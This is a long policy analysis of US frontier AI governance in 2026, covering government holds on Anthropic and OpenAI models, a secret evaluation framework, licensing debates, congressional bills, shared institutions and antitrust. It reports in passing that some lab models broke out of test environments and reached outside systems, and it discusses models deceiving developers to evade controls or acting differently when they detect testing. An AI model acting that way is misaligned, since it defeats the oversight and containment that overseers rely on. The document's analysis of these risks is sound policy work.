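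Most of this had little to do with the flaw Amazon found. Section 3 invites labs to offer early access voluntarily, and Anthropic put its offer in writing while its best products were off the market. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since the company had worked with CAISI for nearly two years and had helped officials develop the order. But a lab whose best products are off the market can't bargain very hard over confidentiality or how long a test may take.

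### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launching it on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but did not expect officials to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 companies. The restriction covered all three versions, including Luna, the small, cheap one.

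OpenAI presented this as a favor to the government that it hoped not to repeat. It accepted the limits as the quickest route to a broad release, but argued that such a process keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. It judged the strongest version, Sol, to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

CAISI then ran more tests. OpenAI sent engineers to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that the model would be available to everyone two days later. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI was by then already expanding the preview worldwide.

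The holds lasted different lengths of time for different users.

| Model and users | Restricted from | Opened or restored | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all users | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| Mythos 5, approved US organizations | June 12 | June 26 | 14 |
| Mythos 5, other partners | June 12 | Still waiting on June 30 | At least 18 |
| GPT-5.6, general public | June 26 | July 9 | 13 |

The legal controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and Fable returned a day after they ended. All the completed holds were shorter than the 30-day window in the order. But if the month of previews counts as part of the review, the government had about six weeks with GPT-5.6. This suggests that the 14 days some companies wanted would be too short, at least when a model worries officials and the testing center has a small staff.

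Anthropic probably suffered more than the six-day difference suggests, because its customers had used Fable for three days and had to switch to a weaker model that evening, while OpenAI's customers had to wait for a model they had never had. The best practical argument for reviewing models properly before release is that a review is much less disruptive than a recall.

### The framework that nobody outside may read

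The White House briefed companies on its unpublished framework on August 4. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The three leading labs had already commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Axios, 2026).

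Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Several agencies share the review. The government keeps each model in a highly secure setting and logs who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the lab's own. If so, a lab could not freely use its new model for research during the review, which would slow development as well as release. The word could also mean government employees, in which case the limit would only protect the lab's secrets. Publishing the sentence of the framework that limits access would clarify which employees it covers.

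Open models appear to be outside the process. That spares their developers a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have official approval. Excluding open models also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington, though a voluntary process could hardly have covered them anyway. It's unclear whether allied governments can be trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

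On September 9, 28 groups asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the effort, and the groups ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, to Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors strong regulation. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts. Officials could keep the test secret and still publish the steps, the deadlines, the definitions and how they choose partners.

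### Is this licensing in all but name?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the president has taken control of frontier model releases without authority from Congress. In the center's view, the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and companies that have watched the government punish Anthropic will not treat its requests as optional. The center often criticizes Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the right, had already made much the same argument in June, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has called the process a "de facto licensing regime".

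The administration rejects the description. After reports that it had approved GPT-5.6's release, an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official cited the order's paragraph on licensing and said that all the testing and meetings were voluntary.

One way to test the claim is to compare each case with an ordinary license.

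| Feature of a license | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company must get permission first | No | Yes, for any foreign user | Not formally |
| Going ahead without it brings a penalty | No | Yes, under export law | None stated |
| Published criteria say who qualifies | No | No | No |
| The company can appeal | No process for it | Only by going to court | There was no formal decision to appeal |

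"In all but name" is too weak for Anthropic's case, because the letter used the word "license" and the law behind it carries penalties. The administration is right that this wasn't licensing under section 3. The order's paragraph on licensing limits only what section 3 authorizes, and the Commerce Department used a different law. The government therefore obeyed the order's wording, though the center calls the controls a stark contradiction of the order and most readers would have thought the order ruled them out.

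Whether OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 voluntarily is harder to judge. It had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26 and could legally have done so, and its chief executive described the change as "bad news". Two weeks earlier, a competitor had lost its best products in an evening. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its good relationship with the government, but that is weak evidence that the decision was voluntary. If the process is voluntary, a company should be able to refuse without suffering for it, but no lab has tested this by refusing.

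The weakest part of the center's claim is that the two cases amount to a system. Both happened in one month, before the framework existed, and OpenAI expected the arrangement to be temporary. A permanent licensing regime would also affect later releases. Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 in August and September, but the public can't tell what officials asked for in return because the framework and CAISI's test reports are secret. The administration could largely refute the claim by publishing them.

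The companies got the burdens of a license without the usual protections, such as known criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The legal scholar Rozenshtein described the letter to Anthropic as "standardless". Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly stop any permit requirement without a plausible basis in statute. That may be true of a permanent rule, but an improvised one can have its effect and end before a judge decides whether it is lawful.

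Secrecy also leaves room for favoritism. The center imagines a president naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other's. Nothing suggests this has happened, but outsiders would have no rule to cite if it did. The center still thinks the government needs some power to stop a dangerous model, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night it received the letter, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in statute.

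### Independent assessors and published criteria

Some fixes don't have to wait for Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director set the standard and also decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to notice.

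The federation proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers are privately run but work for the government, with limits on the work they can do for others. The federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the labs they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorize cloud services.

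FFRDCs are independent of the labs but not of the government. The Pentagon sponsors the centers on the federation's list, and it has spent much of 2026 in court against Anthropic over the supply chain risk designation. A center might hesitate to clear an Anthropic model if the Pentagon didn't want it cleared. Adding an assessor with a different sponsor, such as an Energy Department national laboratory, would reduce that risk.

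The federation admits that an extra assessor takes time and money. It calls this manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, but it doesn't estimate how many days the assessor would add. That depends on what the assessor does. Checking the benchmark itself would mostly take set-up time, repeated when models become too capable for the test. Checking every model would take time for each one. Suppose that takes ten days. If the assessor starts after the NSA has finished, a 30-day review becomes 40 days. If both test the model at once, the review need not get longer, though the lab has to support two teams.

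The second proposal is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. For example, an applicant might have to run a hospital network or a power grid and have staff who can repair flaws quickly. The official framework was supposed to settle who gets early access, but applicants who haven't read it don't know how to qualify. With published criteria, a hospital network could apply before the next model existed, so choosing partners wouldn't delay its release.

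## Turning voluntary promises into standards and law

Even published criteria for trusted partners would not be binding, because officials could ignore them and labs could leave the review at any time. Passing a law is only one of several kinds of work needed to make a promise binding.

### From a promise to a requirement

In September, six AI companies agreed at the White House to ensure, among other things, that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The goal is sensible, since models from three of the six had recently reached outside systems during tests. But the wording is too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept the promise.

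Someone would first have to define "unintended". An agency might treat any contact with a computer as unintended if that computer is not on a list the developer or customer approved beforehand. The same incident would then be a violation at every lab.

The requirement also needs a test with a passing score. Suppose a model does 300 long tasks on a sealed network full of decoy systems and never strays from its list. By a standard statistical rule, if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or 1 percent here. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even at that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day could commit up to 100 violations a day, so a regulator has to decide how many are tolerable. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the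 test as in real use, which is doubtful if it can tell the two apart.

An assessor with full access to the model and nothing to gain from a pass then has to run the test or check the lab's results. Failure has to carry a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a contract or of permission to release the model. And someone needs the authority to replace an outdated test without a new act of Congress.

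### How long a standard takes

The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard. At their mid-2026 pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would release about 56 leading models in that time. Experts spend most of the three years drafting, answering comments from national standards bodies and voting. Companies tend to accept the standard because they helped write it, but a participant who dislikes a rule gets many chances to delay it.

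Some standards have arrived much sooner. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, a year after President Obama ordered it. NIST had a deadline and mostly organized existing standards instead of inventing new ones. Independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in a little over nine months, from September 2024 to July 2025. Both documents were voluntary, so companies had less reason to fight over the wording.

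Some voluntary practices in frontier AI are ready to become standards or law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on having labs write and publish safety frameworks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers public reporting the easiest duty to set up, since labs already publish such reports and lawmakers could borrow formats from California and the EU. But there is no agreed way to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. A deadline helps people agree on a standard when they already know what it should contain, but it does much less when the research is unfinished.

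### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

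The accord had no dates, but the White House published some on December 3 after its AI task force met with the companies, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

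The auditors may start a month before there is a standard to audit against. Each company also sets its own internal standards, so six auditors could check six different things, and a company with low standards could get a cleaner report than a stricter rival. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually fix this. The auditors have no deadline, and because they report to the board, the public may never see their findings.

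The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Companies that break their word run some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that deceives customers, and shareholders can sue over false statements. But a promise this vague is hard to prove false. The task force can also apply pressure. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon memo behind Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, so Anthropic has particular reason to want written rules about who judges its compliance.

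### What other industries learned

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how other American industries enforce security rules. It counts seven regimes, though its overview lists eight, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and defense contractors. The study also draws on interviews in early 2025 with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of them current lab employees. These regimes mostly guard against theft and sabotage, so they are a better guide to protecting model weights than to judging how a model behaves.

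The electric grid is the closest parallel to the White House accord. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body to run voluntary reliability rules. Some companies did not fully follow the rules, and the body had no legal power to enforce them. It eventually concluded that voluntary rules were not enough and asked Congress for enforcement power, which it got in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

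Legal authority did not guarantee a working system, however. The program that approves cloud services for federal agencies fell behind as applications grew, and some agencies used unapproved services instead of waiting. The office that enforces health privacy lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and data breaches rose. Some scanning tools used to certify payment card security missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses passed. The government went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. The law authorizing the chemical plant security program expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce the program's requirements.

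Strict rules may also favor rich companies over small ones. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity to comply. They offer four approaches for frontier AI and rate them as follows.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards under a new law | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization required for sales to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
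| Certification run by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Under the strictest approach, a lab would register its model, assess the risks and submit a security plan. Officials would inspect the lab, try to break into its systems and impose rising penalties for violations. They could also suspend its operations.

Mitch and colleagues think the choice of approach should depend mainly on how dangerous officials expect frontier AI to become, and they do not name a single best one. They lacked the data to say which of the existing regimes produced the best security, so their ratings are informed judgments. Since 2025, several labs' models have broken out of test environments, which favors the stricter approaches. Relying on federal sales would put little pressure on the leading labs, although a smaller supplier might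 change its practices to win a contract.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the missed deadline

On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan starts from measures in California, New York and Illinois. Congress would adopt what they have in common, such as published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and would require yearly independent audits. Federal law would then override state laws on the same risks.

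Congress would also make CAISI permanent and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, labs would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a release. The lab would make the final decision and publish the findings along with its response. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or machines, the lab could release the model without penalty.

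Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain labs only as far as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. At the mid-2026 rates of about two evaluations and 2.8 significant releases a month, at least 29 percent of those models would be released before CAISI had finished evaluating them. A lab might also use up the review period by answering CAISI's questions slowly. Congress could prevent that by pausing the review period while an answer is overdue.

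If the default were reversed, so that a model had to wait until CAISI finished, a CAISI that Congress had severely underfunded could keep a harmless model off the market for months. Letting CAISI extend the deadline once, when it has found something serious, would be a reasonable compromise. Labs could also pay for the extra staff. Drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of new medicines since 1992, in return for commitments on speed.

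Khan's other main worry is that Congress could override state law before a replacement is ready. Congress can override state law in a sentence, but the tests and assessors meant to replace it may take years. California's law is already in force, so moving too early would remove working rules and put nothing in their place. The definitions could also be slow. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Congress could avoid the gap by letting state laws stand until CAISI shows that it can do the work.

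Khan also questions the plan to build a new market of private assessors, because a government team might be faster and more independent when there are so few frontier labs to examine. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, goes further on enforcement. It would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests, an approach modeled on aviation safety.

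### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. Two rely on independent verification organizations, private auditors that test models and check labs' practices.

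| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| What is mandatory | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
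| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Time before it takes effect | 180 days for three key rules in the July version | Needs a regulator and working verifiers first | Almost at once for emergency orders, 18 months for most of the rest |
| Status on December 4, 2026 | July bill, with a revised text released in November | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |

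#### FRONTIER

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It came from a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the seven-week turnaround from draft to bill, which is fast for Congress on any subject.

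*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains the July version of the bill. A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers. The bill also defines a critical safety incident, the kind of term Khan found missing from OpenAI's plan. The definition covers stolen model weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises such a risk.

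State law was the hardest issue. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill was narrower. It would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly left states in charge of how people use AI, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's November revision set a federal minimum that states may exceed. It also added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

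#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Schiff's bill is the clearest example of licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That would help the labs in one respect, since a statute can include deadlines and appeals, which they did not have in June. The verifiers may be the bill's weak point, because if labs choose and pay their own, a verifier known for failing models could lose customers. A regulator could instead assign verifiers to labs and check their work by giving two of them the same model.

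The SAFE AI Act would do the most. It would set standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues say these requirements could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Act might also let CAISI impose something like Amodei's proposed waiting period on every frontier lab.

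If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the main requirements would not start until July 2028. At the mid-2026 pace, labs would release about 28 more leading models in that time. The commerce secretary could use the emergency power to fill some of the gap, but until the new standards applied, officials would face the same uncertainty as in the Fable 5 case, although with clear authority from Congress. A better schedule would start with the easy duties. Labs could begin reporting incidents and publishing their frameworks within a few months, while CAISI worked on the tests that don't exist yet.

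### Voluntary rules or a statute

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Vice President Vance argued on the day of the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A voluntary rule can start quickly, and companies can revise it as soon as they learn that it was wrong. A law about a technology that officials barely understand may require the wrong thing for years, and the outdated guidance for chemical plants shows that this happens. Light rules also cost small developers less.

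Supporters of legislation point to what happened when Congress left other technology companies alone. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media and foreign interference online as failures of that approach. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that AI companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Competition strengthens her case, because a law would put the same costs on every lab.

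A statute would also restrain the government. In August 2026, a group of senators had to ask the administration which legal powers it meant to use to restrict models and which officials would decide (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). If members of Congress did not know, a startup planning its next release was unlikely to. Officials were already restricting models, so the choice in 2026 was seldom between regulation and freedom. A law could require officials to explain when and why they imposed restrictions.

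The case for a statute is stronger, provided it sets the duties and leaves the tests to an agency. The duty to report a stolen model will still make sense in ten years, but a particular hacking benchmark may be useless within a year. Congress could give each test an expiration date, so officials have to renew or replace it. Voluntary agreements would still be useful for trying out new tests before they become binding.

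None of the three bills is close to becoming law. At least 11 other AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

That count comes from *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help all three proposals get hearings. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

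States may pass laws while Congress is still holding hearings. In November, California officials proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors inside the labs. The three leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all have their headquarters in California, so a state law could bind them.

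## Building institutions that labs and governments share

A contract or a law sets out what a lab owes the government, but when a new model arrives, somebody also has to remember what the last one did. In 2026 that was often whoever had handled the latest crisis. A standing institution has permanent staff, a budget and a legal basis, so it can keep knowledge that would be lost between separate deals. Testers who have examined five versions of Claude know which of their tests have stopped working and which tasks the model refuses but is able to do, while a new team would have to learn this from scratch.

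A shared institution can also combine rival labs' findings to estimate how many software flaws they have all missed, which no lab could do alone. Suppose one lab's model finds 100 flaws in a program, another's finds 80, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The second lab found a fifth of the first lab's flaws, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which puts the total near 400. (In general, the estimate is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each lab found and *m* is the number on both lists.) Together the labs have found 160, so about 240 remain. The true number is probably higher, because similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate.

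An institution with a basis in statute can outlast the president who set it up. Los Alamos has operated under 15 presidents, whereas the next president could revoke Executive Order 14409 in a day. But a badly designed institution may last just as long as a good one.

The four American arrangements below differ mostly in how much they own and what they can compel.

| | National laboratories' AI partnerships | Genesis Mission | Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Frontier Security Institute |
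|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Laboratories from 1943 | November 2025 | July 2026 | Not stated |
| Owner | Energy Department, mostly through contractors | Energy Department, with over a dozen agencies taking part | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon | Private affiliate of the Center for AI Safety |
| Money | $150 million through 2026 for joint AI models | About $5 billion, plus $2.4 billion in company tools and credits | Existing agency budgets | Not stated |
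| Powers | Control of their own data, sites and supercomputers | Awards research money | Ranks flaws and passes them on, but can't order repairs | None |
| Results so far | OpenAI models running at Los Alamos | 297 projects selected | Reports coming in, with no count at launch | None listed |

### The national laboratories and the Genesis Mission

According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, AI companies want the national laboratories' scientific data and supercomputers. The labs hold decades of data, much of it still raw, and their supercomputers can generate new data by simulating nuclear reactions, aging materials and weapons effects at a scale nobody else can match. A model can suggest an experiment, a supercomputer can run it, and the result can help train the next model. This appeals to companies running short of good training material from the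 internet.

Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and researchers at Sandia are developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. Because the laboratories own the data and the machines, they would keep both if a company left, while an agency that only rents a model would keep much less.

The partnerships also create security risks. A hacker who wants a company's model weights might break into an unclassified network close to nuclear research. CSIS warns that American officials could mistake the theft for reconnaissance of nuclear weapons and respond far more harshly. Hackers could also target a partner with weaker security. CSIS therefore wants strict identity checks for anyone who uses laboratory data, and wants the most sensitive data to stay in the laboratories.

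The Genesis Mission is the government's attempt to turn such partnerships into a national program. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it aims to double scientific productivity within a decade and that Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads it. A consortium for private partners followed in February 2026. By early June, the program had received more than 5,000 proposals and Japan had signed a $1 billion information-sharing partnership, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

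The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named the first winners on July 22. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the projects, in fields that include fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). The number of winners reached 297 on October 8, about 6 percent of the number of proposals Gil reported in June (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

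Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reports that several agencies contribute to the mission's budget. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. These pledges are worth less than their face value because a dollar of computing credit usually costs the company less than a dollar to provide. Scientists who build their experiments around one company's tools may also find it hard to switch when the credits run out.

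Selecting 297 projects isn't yet a scientific result. Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year, and it's not obvious how to measure productivity. Counting papers would be misleading now that AI makes them easy to write. It would be better to record how long a laboratory takes to get from a design to a tested material or reactor part, and to start recording before the new tools arrive.

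Gil told Axios that to last, the program needs more research money from Congress and a bipartisan law making it permanent. He has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. If the reports are right, some of the gains will come at the expense of science the department was already paying for.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators (Federal Register). On July 14, the administration announced it as Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in reports and relied on agencies' existing powers and resources.

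The law firm Wiley Rein explains the process in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Companies send in flaws that AI models have found. Gold Eagle checks that they are real, merges duplicates and ranks them by urgency. It then discloses them through VINCE, an existing platform that CISA uses to coordinate repairs with software makers. Gold Eagle is also supposed to coordinate scanning so that teams don't duplicate work on some programs and overlook others.

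It is less clear who runs Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with three other bodies in support. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no guidance on how to join, what would stay confidential or how officials would rank flaws.

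A company that reports an unrepaired flaw is telling the government how to break into its product, so it will want to know how the government will protect it. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, complains in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there is little detail about this. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits a company's liability for sharing information about threats and gives it some protection from antitrust law. The act was due to expire less than four weeks after Wiley Rein published its advice on September 3. Congress could give Gold Eagle a much stronger legal basis by making those protections permanent and writing the clearinghouse into the same law.

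*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. That seems about right. Software maintainers were already far behind on the flaws Mythos had found, so they need a short list of the most important ones and people to fix them. A monthly count of reports, confirmed flaws and completed repairs would show whether the program is helping, without revealing details of any particular flaw.

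### A private go-between

The Frontier Security Institute wants to pass a broader range of findings from labs to agencies. Under the plan in its *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, labs would share what they learn, and the institute would combine the findings, remove the labs' names and rewrite the result for the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and Congress. The institute also plans research on nuclear deterrence, a week-long course with George Mason University for federal policymakers, and a framework with the company Scale AI for testing models on military tasks.

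Labs have some reason to want a go-between. A lab that warns publicly about a rival's model will seem to be attacking a competitor, and one that reports a danger in its own model may lose customers. But removing names doesn't hide much when there are only about five labs, and a date or technical detail would often reveal which lab it was. The institute could wait until two labs had reported something similar, but that would delay the most urgent warnings.

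Scale AI's role creates a different problem because Meta bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. A firm that one developer partly owns would help design the tests for all of them. The institute also can't require labs to share information. CAISI can't either, but it can test models itself, so a private body would be most useful for collecting information that labs don't want to give directly to the government.

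### What antitrust law allows

When labs share findings directly, their antitrust risk depends on what they agree to do, because the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Several labs have exchanged safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded in 2023. The Frontier Security Institute's claim that labs cannot share findings directly without antitrust exposure is therefore too sweeping.

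| What rival labs might do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Tell each other about a hacking method or software flaw | Low, especially while the 2015 act is in force |
| Develop a common safety test | Usually low if each lab still sets its own prices and release dates |
| Separately call for slower development | Low unless there is evidence of a private agreement |
| Agree to hold back their next models | High |

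On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI is an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had published his call for a slowdown six days earlier and had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

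The case looks weak. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule. And both Anthropic and OpenAI released leading models that month, so it would be hard to prove that subscribers had received less. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and if a case goes far enough, the plaintiffs' lawyers can read the companies' internal messages. A cautious company lawyer might tell engineers to avoid conversations the law would allow.

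An actual agreement to delay models would be much harder to defend, even if the labs made it for good reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that privately agreed to Amodei's 60-day wait would face the same objection.

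The remedy therefore depends on the kind of cooperation. To let labs share information, the Justice Department could issue guidance or tell them in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favored guidance over a formal exemption. A joint delay would require a new statute or use of the president's power under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

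### The cryptography disclosure

In late 2026, researchers at two rival labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. The labs had to share this dangerous discovery with the government and warn the public without helping attackers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

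| Who learned of the weaknesses | When |
|---|---|
| Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI | In "recent months" |
| The US government | "Promptly" afterward, according to the labs |
| Cloudflare, a large internet company, and Britain's cyber agency | By December 3 |
| Operators of national security systems and the public | December 2, without the names of the affected algorithms |
| The public, in the labs' own account of what they had found | December 5 |

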